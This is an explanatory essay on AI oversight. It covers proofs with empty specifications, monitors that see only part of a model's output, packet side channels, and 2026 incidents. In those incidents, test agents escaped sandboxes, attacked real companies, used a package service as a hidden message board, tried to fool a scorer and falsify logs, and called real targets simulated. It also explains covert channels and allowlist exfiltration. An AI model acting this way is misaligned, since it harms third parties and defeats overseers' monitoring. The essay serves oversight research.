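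Moon and Varshney also rely on a small unverified interface program to turn the model's output into one of the permitted actions, and they have to trust the Dafny verifier and its compiler. Fonseca and colleagues found that when someone interrupted Dafny, which IronFleet also used, on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files were correct. Dafny's developers have since fixed this.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ten most important priorities, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Rules for what agents may do came third, and formal verification of security properties, for example to stop an AI from sending out data without permission, came ninth. The two are connected because a proof like the one for PocketFlow can only enforce rules that someone has already written.

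### Specifications that hold for empty reasons

Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs, starting from a template of safety properties. One of their two test agents searched documents before answering, and the template had no fields for what this agent did. In one set-up, the AI writing the specification had access to the agent's code. It identified the mismatch and left a field of the template unused, which made the safety property about that field true in every case.

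To see how this can happen, suppose R is the list of files that the agent has read, and the property is

for every file p in R, p is inside the workspace.

If the specification never adds anything to the list R, R stays empty and the property is true, even if the agent reads every password on the computer.

The specification had passed three checks designed to catch bad specifications. One confirmed that it was well formed. The other two confirmed that the verifier rejected the proof when the pipeline removed most of its content or added a plausible error. But these checks examined a different part of the proof. When the AI could not see the agent's code, it had to describe the agent's actions in the template's terms, and the property was no longer empty. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that every safety property applies to something that can happen.

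People make the same mistake. The other specification bug that Fonseca and colleagues found was in an example program for Chapar. When a post said a photo had been uploaded, the program was supposed to check that the photo was there. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which was always true because the program had just read the word "Uploaded" in it.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Researchers asked an AI tool to translate the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into a formal language. (The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met, and the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

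Formal statements that pass a checker but don't mean what was intended appear to be common. When one AI system translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements, the proof checker could process 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% of the translations meant the same as the original. In another test, leading models wrote descriptions of real software that were almost always well formed but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time.

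As proofs become easier to produce, people therefore have more specifications to review. This is probably less of a problem for the 123 libraries than for most projects, because "no crash" means much the same for every program and the proofs start from existing tests that already ran the libraries' code.

### Can anyone prove a whole AI system safe?

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its software. Their scheme defines safety relative to a world model. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with the very large assumption that the world behaves as the model describes. No other component can establish this assumption, so the evidence for it has to come from science and observation.

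In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this evidence is not available, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading supporters of the approach have mostly dismissed them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is even more sceptical about proposals that require a model of biology, and compares them to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

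Dalrymple and colleagues don't demand certainty, since their verifier may produce a limit on the risk instead of a proof of safety. But the world model still matters, because

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is wrong) + P(harm, if the model is right).

Suppose the verifier shows that the risk is one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The upper limit on the total risk is then just over 5%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

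In a reply to Dickson, one supporter of provable safety accepted most of the specific points but not the conclusion. The supporter wrote that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but that adversaries will soon be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics. A later reply predicted that AI would make theorem proving and verified software widely available.

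The 123 libraries show that prediction coming true for software. This answers the objection that proofs take too much work, but not the objection about the physical world, because skill at proving theorems doesn't supply missing facts about biology. AI may help scientists discover those facts, but that requires experiments and measurements.

Another commenter on Dickson's essay wrote that chip designers prove small parts of a chip correct and test the larger design with random inputs. In one project, proving that a circuit divides numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. AI developers could combine proofs and tests in the same way, although random tests are much better at finding accidental failures than flaws an attacker would exploit.

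The strength of the critics' argument depends on the type of harm. Moon and Varshney needed to model only the framework and its actions, not the physical world. A proof like theirs could ensure that an agent orders DNA only from approved suppliers. But proving that the DNA is harmless would require the model of biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers far out of reach.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete. Anthropic didn't have to choose between verified software and general AI for the 123 libraries, because Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the proofs. The proofs establish properties of the libraries, but not of Claude.

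## Monitors that see only some of what a system puts out

Nobody has proved much about the behaviour of a large language model such as Claude, so developers use monitors to watch what it does. Monitors can catch only behaviour that leaves some trace in what they read.

### Two runs that look the same

Let y be everything a system does during one run, including the text it writes, the files it changes and the time it takes. A monitor receives only part of y, its view v(y), and its verdict m depends on nothing else. So

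if v(y₁) = v(y₂), then m(v(y₁)) = m(v(y₂)).

Suppose an AI agent works on the same bug in two separate runs and ends both with "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." In one run, it also changed the file that controls who can log in. A monitor that reads only the final text receives the same sentence from both runs, so it can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is. If it flags that sentence with probability p, it catches a share p of the harmful runs and wrongly flags the same share of the harmless ones. It needs a list of the changed files to distinguish them.

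Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it catches by the share of good runs it lets through. When good and bad runs look the same to the monitor, it flags the same share p of each, so its score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

Usually the view contains some clues. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt X and the reasoning Z with one that reads only the prompt. If Y is the property to detect, the gain in accuracy δ satisfies

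0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning gives about Y beyond what the prompt already gives. If the reasoning gives none, reading it can't help. If it gives 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

The lower limit of zero means that reading more never makes an ideal monitor worse, but it can make a real monitor worse, because the monitor may misunderstand the reasoning or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Anwar and colleagues expect wrong conclusions to be the main problem with current models.

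### The confinement problem

Computer scientists were studying partial views long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, and asks how to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. If the program gives wrong results, the customer has evidence of it, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson distinguishes three kinds of channel:

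- Storage channels are places where the program can write something that others can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill for using the program. The amount on the bill can encode a few extra bits.
- Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can notice the slowdown.

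A program that can't call any other program can't leak information, but it also can't do much, because even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. Someone therefore has to list every channel so that the operating system can block each one. Lampson gives six examples, which cover every channel he could think of, and warns that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel".

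The list of channels is hard to complete because anything one program can affect and another can detect may serve as one. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that the core of an operating system obeyed a standard set of rules about who may read and write what. The system's designer then explained that a program with access to secrets could still send signals by using up the disk quota, which a program without access could detect. Later tools that searched for channels automatically often reported channels that didn't exist.

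Lampson's solution is to let the customer decide in advance everything that outsiders can observe, including the bill and the running time. The operating system may then have to slow the program down to match those choices. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but closing covert channels makes the computer unreasonably slow.

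An easier option is to limit how fast a covert channel can leak. One US guideline treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. But Millen points out that the most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes even at one bit per second.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Encryption guarantees that an eavesdropper can't read a message, but it usually doesn't hide the message's size or timing. With the methods that protect most web traffic, the encrypted message is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Chatbots send their answers in small pieces as they generate them, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An eavesdropper therefore sees a series of sizes and intervals that depends on the answer.

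In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of network packets reveal what a conversation with a language model is about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 language models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on 20 versions left out of the training.

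They scored the classifiers on a scale where 100% means perfect separation. The paper states that the score exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its table shows only 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. Google's and Amazon's models were less exposed, scoring between 71% and 84%.

In real traffic, few conversations would be about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. In that projection, an eavesdropper would catch 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms for 17 models.

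The evidence for this projection is weak. For several models, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce this drop, so the test set was probably about that size. Even with no false alarms in 2,300 questions, the true false alarm rate could be as high as one in 770, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

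A blog post about Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study (2025) acknowledges that the precision figures are projections from limited data but still calls the threat practical. The results could understate the risk, because the attack improved with more training data and an eavesdropper could combine several conversations by the same person.

The researchers tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Adding random text to each piece reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though this worked much better for most other models. Inserting dummy messages reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending equal-sized pieces at a constant rate would give strong protection, much like Lampson's solution, but use more bandwidth and slow the answers.

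McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. Microsoft tested the protection on its Azure service and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there, although, according to the paper, better attacks could change this.

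### What a monitor of a language model can read

An eavesdropper fails if all conversations look alike, whereas a monitor works only if harmful behaviour looks different from harmless behaviour. Monitors of language models use four main views of the model, and each leaves something out.

| View | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The answer the user receives | Actions, and the reasons for the answer |
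| Actions | Commands the model runs and the results it gets back | The reasons for them, and any effects the results don't show |
| Written reasoning | What the model writes before it answers or acts | Any thinking the model doesn't put into words, and what its actions actually did |
| Internal activations | Numbers the network computes as it runs | Effects on the outside world |

Guan and colleagues compared some of these views in 24 test environments, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Reading only actions and final answers gave middling results. Reading only the written reasoning worked much better, even though the monitor then couldn't see what the model had done. Reading everything worked best.

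One test gave models coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any model that passed had cheated. Some models discussed the cheating in their reasoning, while others never mentioned it. Detection also depends on whether the monitor can understand the reasoning. For example, a monitor that doesn't understand French can't use reasoning written in French.

Developers can sometimes get more text to check by asking the model afterwards whether it did anything questionable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that such questions help, mostly because of what the model writes in its new reasoning, which reveals more than its reply.

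What a monitor sees can also become less informative without any sign that the model is hiding something. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that run the same layers several times. In several examples, repeating the layers more times led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned a hint in the prompt, although the reasoning still did. A monitor that reads only answers and actions has less evidence in such cases.

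Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which the model has access to tools.

### Judging an answer together with its conversation

"Yes, you can mix them" is a harmless answer to a question about two colours of paint but could be a dangerous answer to one about two cleaning products. A monitor that sees only the answer has to treat both cases alike.

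*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads only the model's answer, so neither sees the whole exchange. In an automated test, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

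One tester of an earlier version seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a fault in the delivery software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

Further testing showed that some harmful answers looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They paid people to attack both designs and counted the serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

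| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final version with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Two vulnerabilities are too few to show much on their own. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, and chance would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems combined provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the old rate would have produced about 19. But the researchers also changed the test questions, the payments and the underlying models, so the wider view may not explain the whole improvement.

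The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair. The final version uses only 3.5% as much as the old pair, because a probe checks every conversation and passes only about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The probe adds little compute because it takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which the model has to calculate anyway. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary queries.

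### Testing monitors on past incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had run these monitors during the tests. The table shows the results for three of the monitors.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
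| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with written reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Offline monitor, without written reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Probably missed | Not reported |

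The cyber classifiers look for hacking of any kind. They would have stopped all three runs near the beginning, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would also have stopped the permitted part of the exercise, so evaluators can't use them in such tests. Stopping the runs wouldn't show that the classifiers can tell a simulated target from a real one.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It mostly failed to stop the internal research model, possibly because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its real target after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and auto mode blocked it again.

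The offline monitor, which reads records after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the share flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Anwar and colleagues describe this kind of error, in which more information leads a real monitor to a worse conclusion. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor detected the internal research model's attack only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it.

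Anthropic also tested new live monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and found that they reliably caught these attempts. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the company built the monitors in response to these incidents. Their performance on a different kind of incident is harder to predict.

A more basic problem was that Anthropic's monitoring had largely left out evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

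### When several monitors miss the same thing

Developers often combine monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful runs, and a run gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

Three monitors that each miss 5% of runs can together miss anywhere from none, if no run escapes all three, to 5%, if they all miss the same runs. The developer therefore has to find out how much their misses overlap.

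Even a small overlap in what the monitors miss can greatly increase the number of harmful runs that go undetected. Suppose each of three monitors misses 5% of harmful runs, including 1% that none of them can see, and their other misses are independent. About 1.007% of harmful runs then escape all three, roughly 80 times as many as if all misses were independent. As with the sandbox's open network routes, an attacker who finds one method that all three monitors miss can use it every time.

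On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. But these attackers had not been trying to beat the probe and the classifier at once. The test of the final version is better evidence of whether attackers can do that. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability.

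The arrangement of monitors also affects how many harmful runs they miss. If a monitor that uses little compute selects which runs go to one that uses more, a harmful run is caught only when both flag it. If each misses 5% of harmful runs and their misses are independent, the pair misses 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%, compared with 0.25% if either could stop a run alone. Designers therefore make the first monitor very sensitive and accept that it will send many harmless runs to the second. Letting any monitor stop a run also increases false alarms. Three monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless runs could together flag up to 3%.

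Monitors that see the same part of a system's output share the blind spots that come from that limited view. Three monitors that read only the final text would all miss the changed login file, even if different companies had built them. In Anthropic's test, running the offline monitor both with and without the written reasoning would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms. Anthropic now advises companies that test its models to monitor network activity as well as reasoning and actions. A record of network connections can show that a model has reached an outside address, even if the model describes that address as part of a simulation.

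## Sandboxes and the routes they leave open

A sandbox should make harmful actions impossible, including those a monitor would fail to recognise. In 2026, several organisations that test AI models found that the models had acted against real people or companies from inside test environments. Some of these sandboxes were open by mistake. In one case the models got out through a service they had permission to use, and in another the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

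### Three boundaries

A sandbox for a language model has three boundaries, which may not match:

- The intended boundary is what the people in charge want the model to reach.
- The enforced boundary is what the computers and the network actually let it reach.
- The described boundary is what the prompt tells the model about where it can or may go.

A sandbox for an ordinary program has two boundaries, the one its designers intended and the one the system enforces. A language model also reads a description of its sandbox, which adds a third boundary and affects how the model interprets what it finds. If the prompt describes a sandbox with no internet access but someone has left the connection open, the model may treat a real website as a fake built for the test.

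How the restriction is worded also matters. If the sandbox fails to block the connection, the statement "You have no internet access" becomes false, but a model can still follow the instruction "Do not use the internet."

### How a sandbox limits network access

Testers usually run a model's commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and programs but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, which isolates it more strongly. Network isolation limits which other computers the sandbox can contact. A firewall, for example, checks each attempted connection against a list of rules and blocks any they don't allow.

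Complete isolation would make many programming tasks impossible because they require installing software packages from public registries. Operators therefore often let the model contact one internal service that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies. This gives the model an indirect path to the internet, so the isolation depends on the service fetching nothing except packages.

A permitted service often requires a credential, such as a password or a digital key, which determines what its holder may do. Giving every sandbox the same credential is convenient, but the service then can't use it to tell the sandboxes apart. If the credential allows writing, a model in one sandbox can also leave a file where a model in another will find it, which makes the file a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

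### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found the first three incidents. By the time it published, it had reached two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic followed with a wider scan of about 481 million records. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

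The four incidents took place in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the tests came from one outside partner, Irregular. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search for the hidden text.

| Model | What it did on the real internet | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
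| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system | Simulated, until it recognised the company |

Three of the models went looking elsewhere after failing to reach or break into their assigned target. Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional company before it found a real one with almost the same name. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task because it had become impossible, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

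Mythos 5 reached the internet within its first 30 actions. It planned to get its malicious code onto the fictional company's machines by publishing it as a package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It then spent more than a thousand actions trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed the package all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

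### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models had a false description of their environment, so they could arguably mistake real systems for simulated ones. The company was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined, stopped when it identified its target as real.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Much of the new evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through one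 of the original runs, often after editing what it had seen.

Mythos 5 did worst. When researchers showed each result from the run separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of restarts in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of the restarts.

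These results count against the July explanation. If the false description had been the whole cause, evidence correcting it should have changed the model's behavior.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring. When researchers restarted it at the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time if each group of ten gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, but it might never have stopped if its decisions were strongly correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. But when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

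Opus 4.7 needed a different correction because it had already identified the company as real. It lacked information about permission, which the original prompt had not covered. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old only reduced the share of restarts in which it acted against the company from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, almost all of it reading rather than changing anything, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

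Other models faced with the same open route often behaved differently, so the choice of model affected the harm. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it had decided to publish its package, it declined to continue about 23% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5, started from the same point, declined every time. But in a different incident, Opus 5 almost never held back when researchers put it in the research model's place, just before that model attacked its target's neighbours.

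The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The shared supplier explains why the same kind of opening appeared four times, but not why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence changed. Anthropic says that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, and also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails.

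METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and let METR see records from outside the incident period and speak to Anthropic employees, who could share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. METR had also checked its own tests, and at the end of August METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

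### Repeating the test in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would do such things, so Anthropic built a simulated version with a realistic imitation of the internet. The task could not be solved within the permitted area. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. They also ran ordinary programming and data tasks that no model could complete without testing or crossing its sandbox's limits.

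| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but no better than the three older models in the table on severely harmful actions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

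The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because another AI system simulated the surroundings and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models meet impossible tasks like these in practice. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful, its output had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

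Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating a model's attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, where an attack would harm nobody. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other developers. The original incidents support their recommendation, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

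### OpenAI's permitted package service

OpenAI's sandboxes enforced much more isolation than the ones in Anthropic's incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran as agents in separate containers and, in the tests that led to the incident, had no direct internet access. They could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted. The agents used this service as a message board and later used it to get out of their sandboxes.

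| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around this time an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test that is using the service as a message board, and they decide the test need not stop |
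| 5–6 July | After the service breaks down, OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and closes the known routes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with that intrusion |
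| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The agents didn't have to break in to leave the early notes, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential and the service let them write files with it. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the service to reach other parts of the network. Even after the breakdown in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise how significant the message board was.

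The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Within 47 hours, agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach an outside website. OpenAI had removed the shared credential and blocked the routes the agents had used earlier. But the agents could still contact the service, and the service could still contact the internet, so any remaining flaw in the service could reopen the path.

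The agents also replaced the message board, this time by putting messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Removing those permissions would have stopped the agents from using the service as intended.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The sandboxes should have kept the agents apart from one another, but one shared service connected them all.

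Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a program through a particular flaw, and some of the flaws may not allow this. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as a correct answer. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

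The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may be about different copies of the records. If they aren't, they conflict, which matters to anyone using such records to reconstruct an escape.

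The independent report covers so much material that its authors left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the authors say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI investigated them, so the account of the missed signals comes from OpenAI alone.

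### When the testers leave the internet open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access, so they did not need to escape a sandbox to get online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute also switches off some safety filters to see what the models can do. AISI still intended certain actions to be off limits, but no firewall blocked them.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the totals. Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run among the other 79.

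According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI states that no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic writes that the actions affected real people and organisations. These statements are compatible if an unsuccessful attempt to deceive someone counts as an effect but not as harm.

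This case weakens the explanation that the models misbehaved in July only because someone had misinformed them about the network. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 still reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. A network rule would not have helped much unless it blocked the whole site, because honest and malicious contributions to a software project go to the same address.

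### Permitted destinations as exits

An outside attacker can exploit the same weakness without entering the sandbox. Coding agents often have access to private files while they read material written by strangers, such as web pages, bug reports and documentation. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, a technique known as prompt injection, and an agent that follows them can send private data out of the sandbox.

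Many sandboxes defend against this with an allowlist, a list of the only sites an agent may contact. That stops the agent from sending anything to a server that only the attacker controls. But an allowlist usually approves whole sites, and a popular site may have millions of accounts. If the agent may upload files to a code-hosting site, it can upload them to the attacker's account there as easily as to its owner's. Both uploads appear to the firewall as encrypted connections to an approved address.

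OpenAI reports that after the agents in the OpenAI incident entered Hugging Face's systems, they used public datasets on the platform to pass commands and results back and forth and to store copies of private data. People use the platform to share data, so the traffic's destination alone was little evidence of an attack.

Limiting an agent to reading from a site reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the choice of what to read carries information. An agent that requests one of 1,024 pages reveals log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to whoever can see the requests. At that rate, the 512-bit key in Millen's example would take 52 requests. In Lampson's example, the bill could leak the customer's data in a similar way, since the program's owner was entitled to see it.

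Operators can reduce the risk of leaks by permitting particular accounts instead of whole sites, by asking a person to approve uploads, or by not giving private data to an agent that reads text from strangers. All three make the agent less useful. Keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox protects them, since a program inside can't send out a key it has never had, and it limits the agent less.

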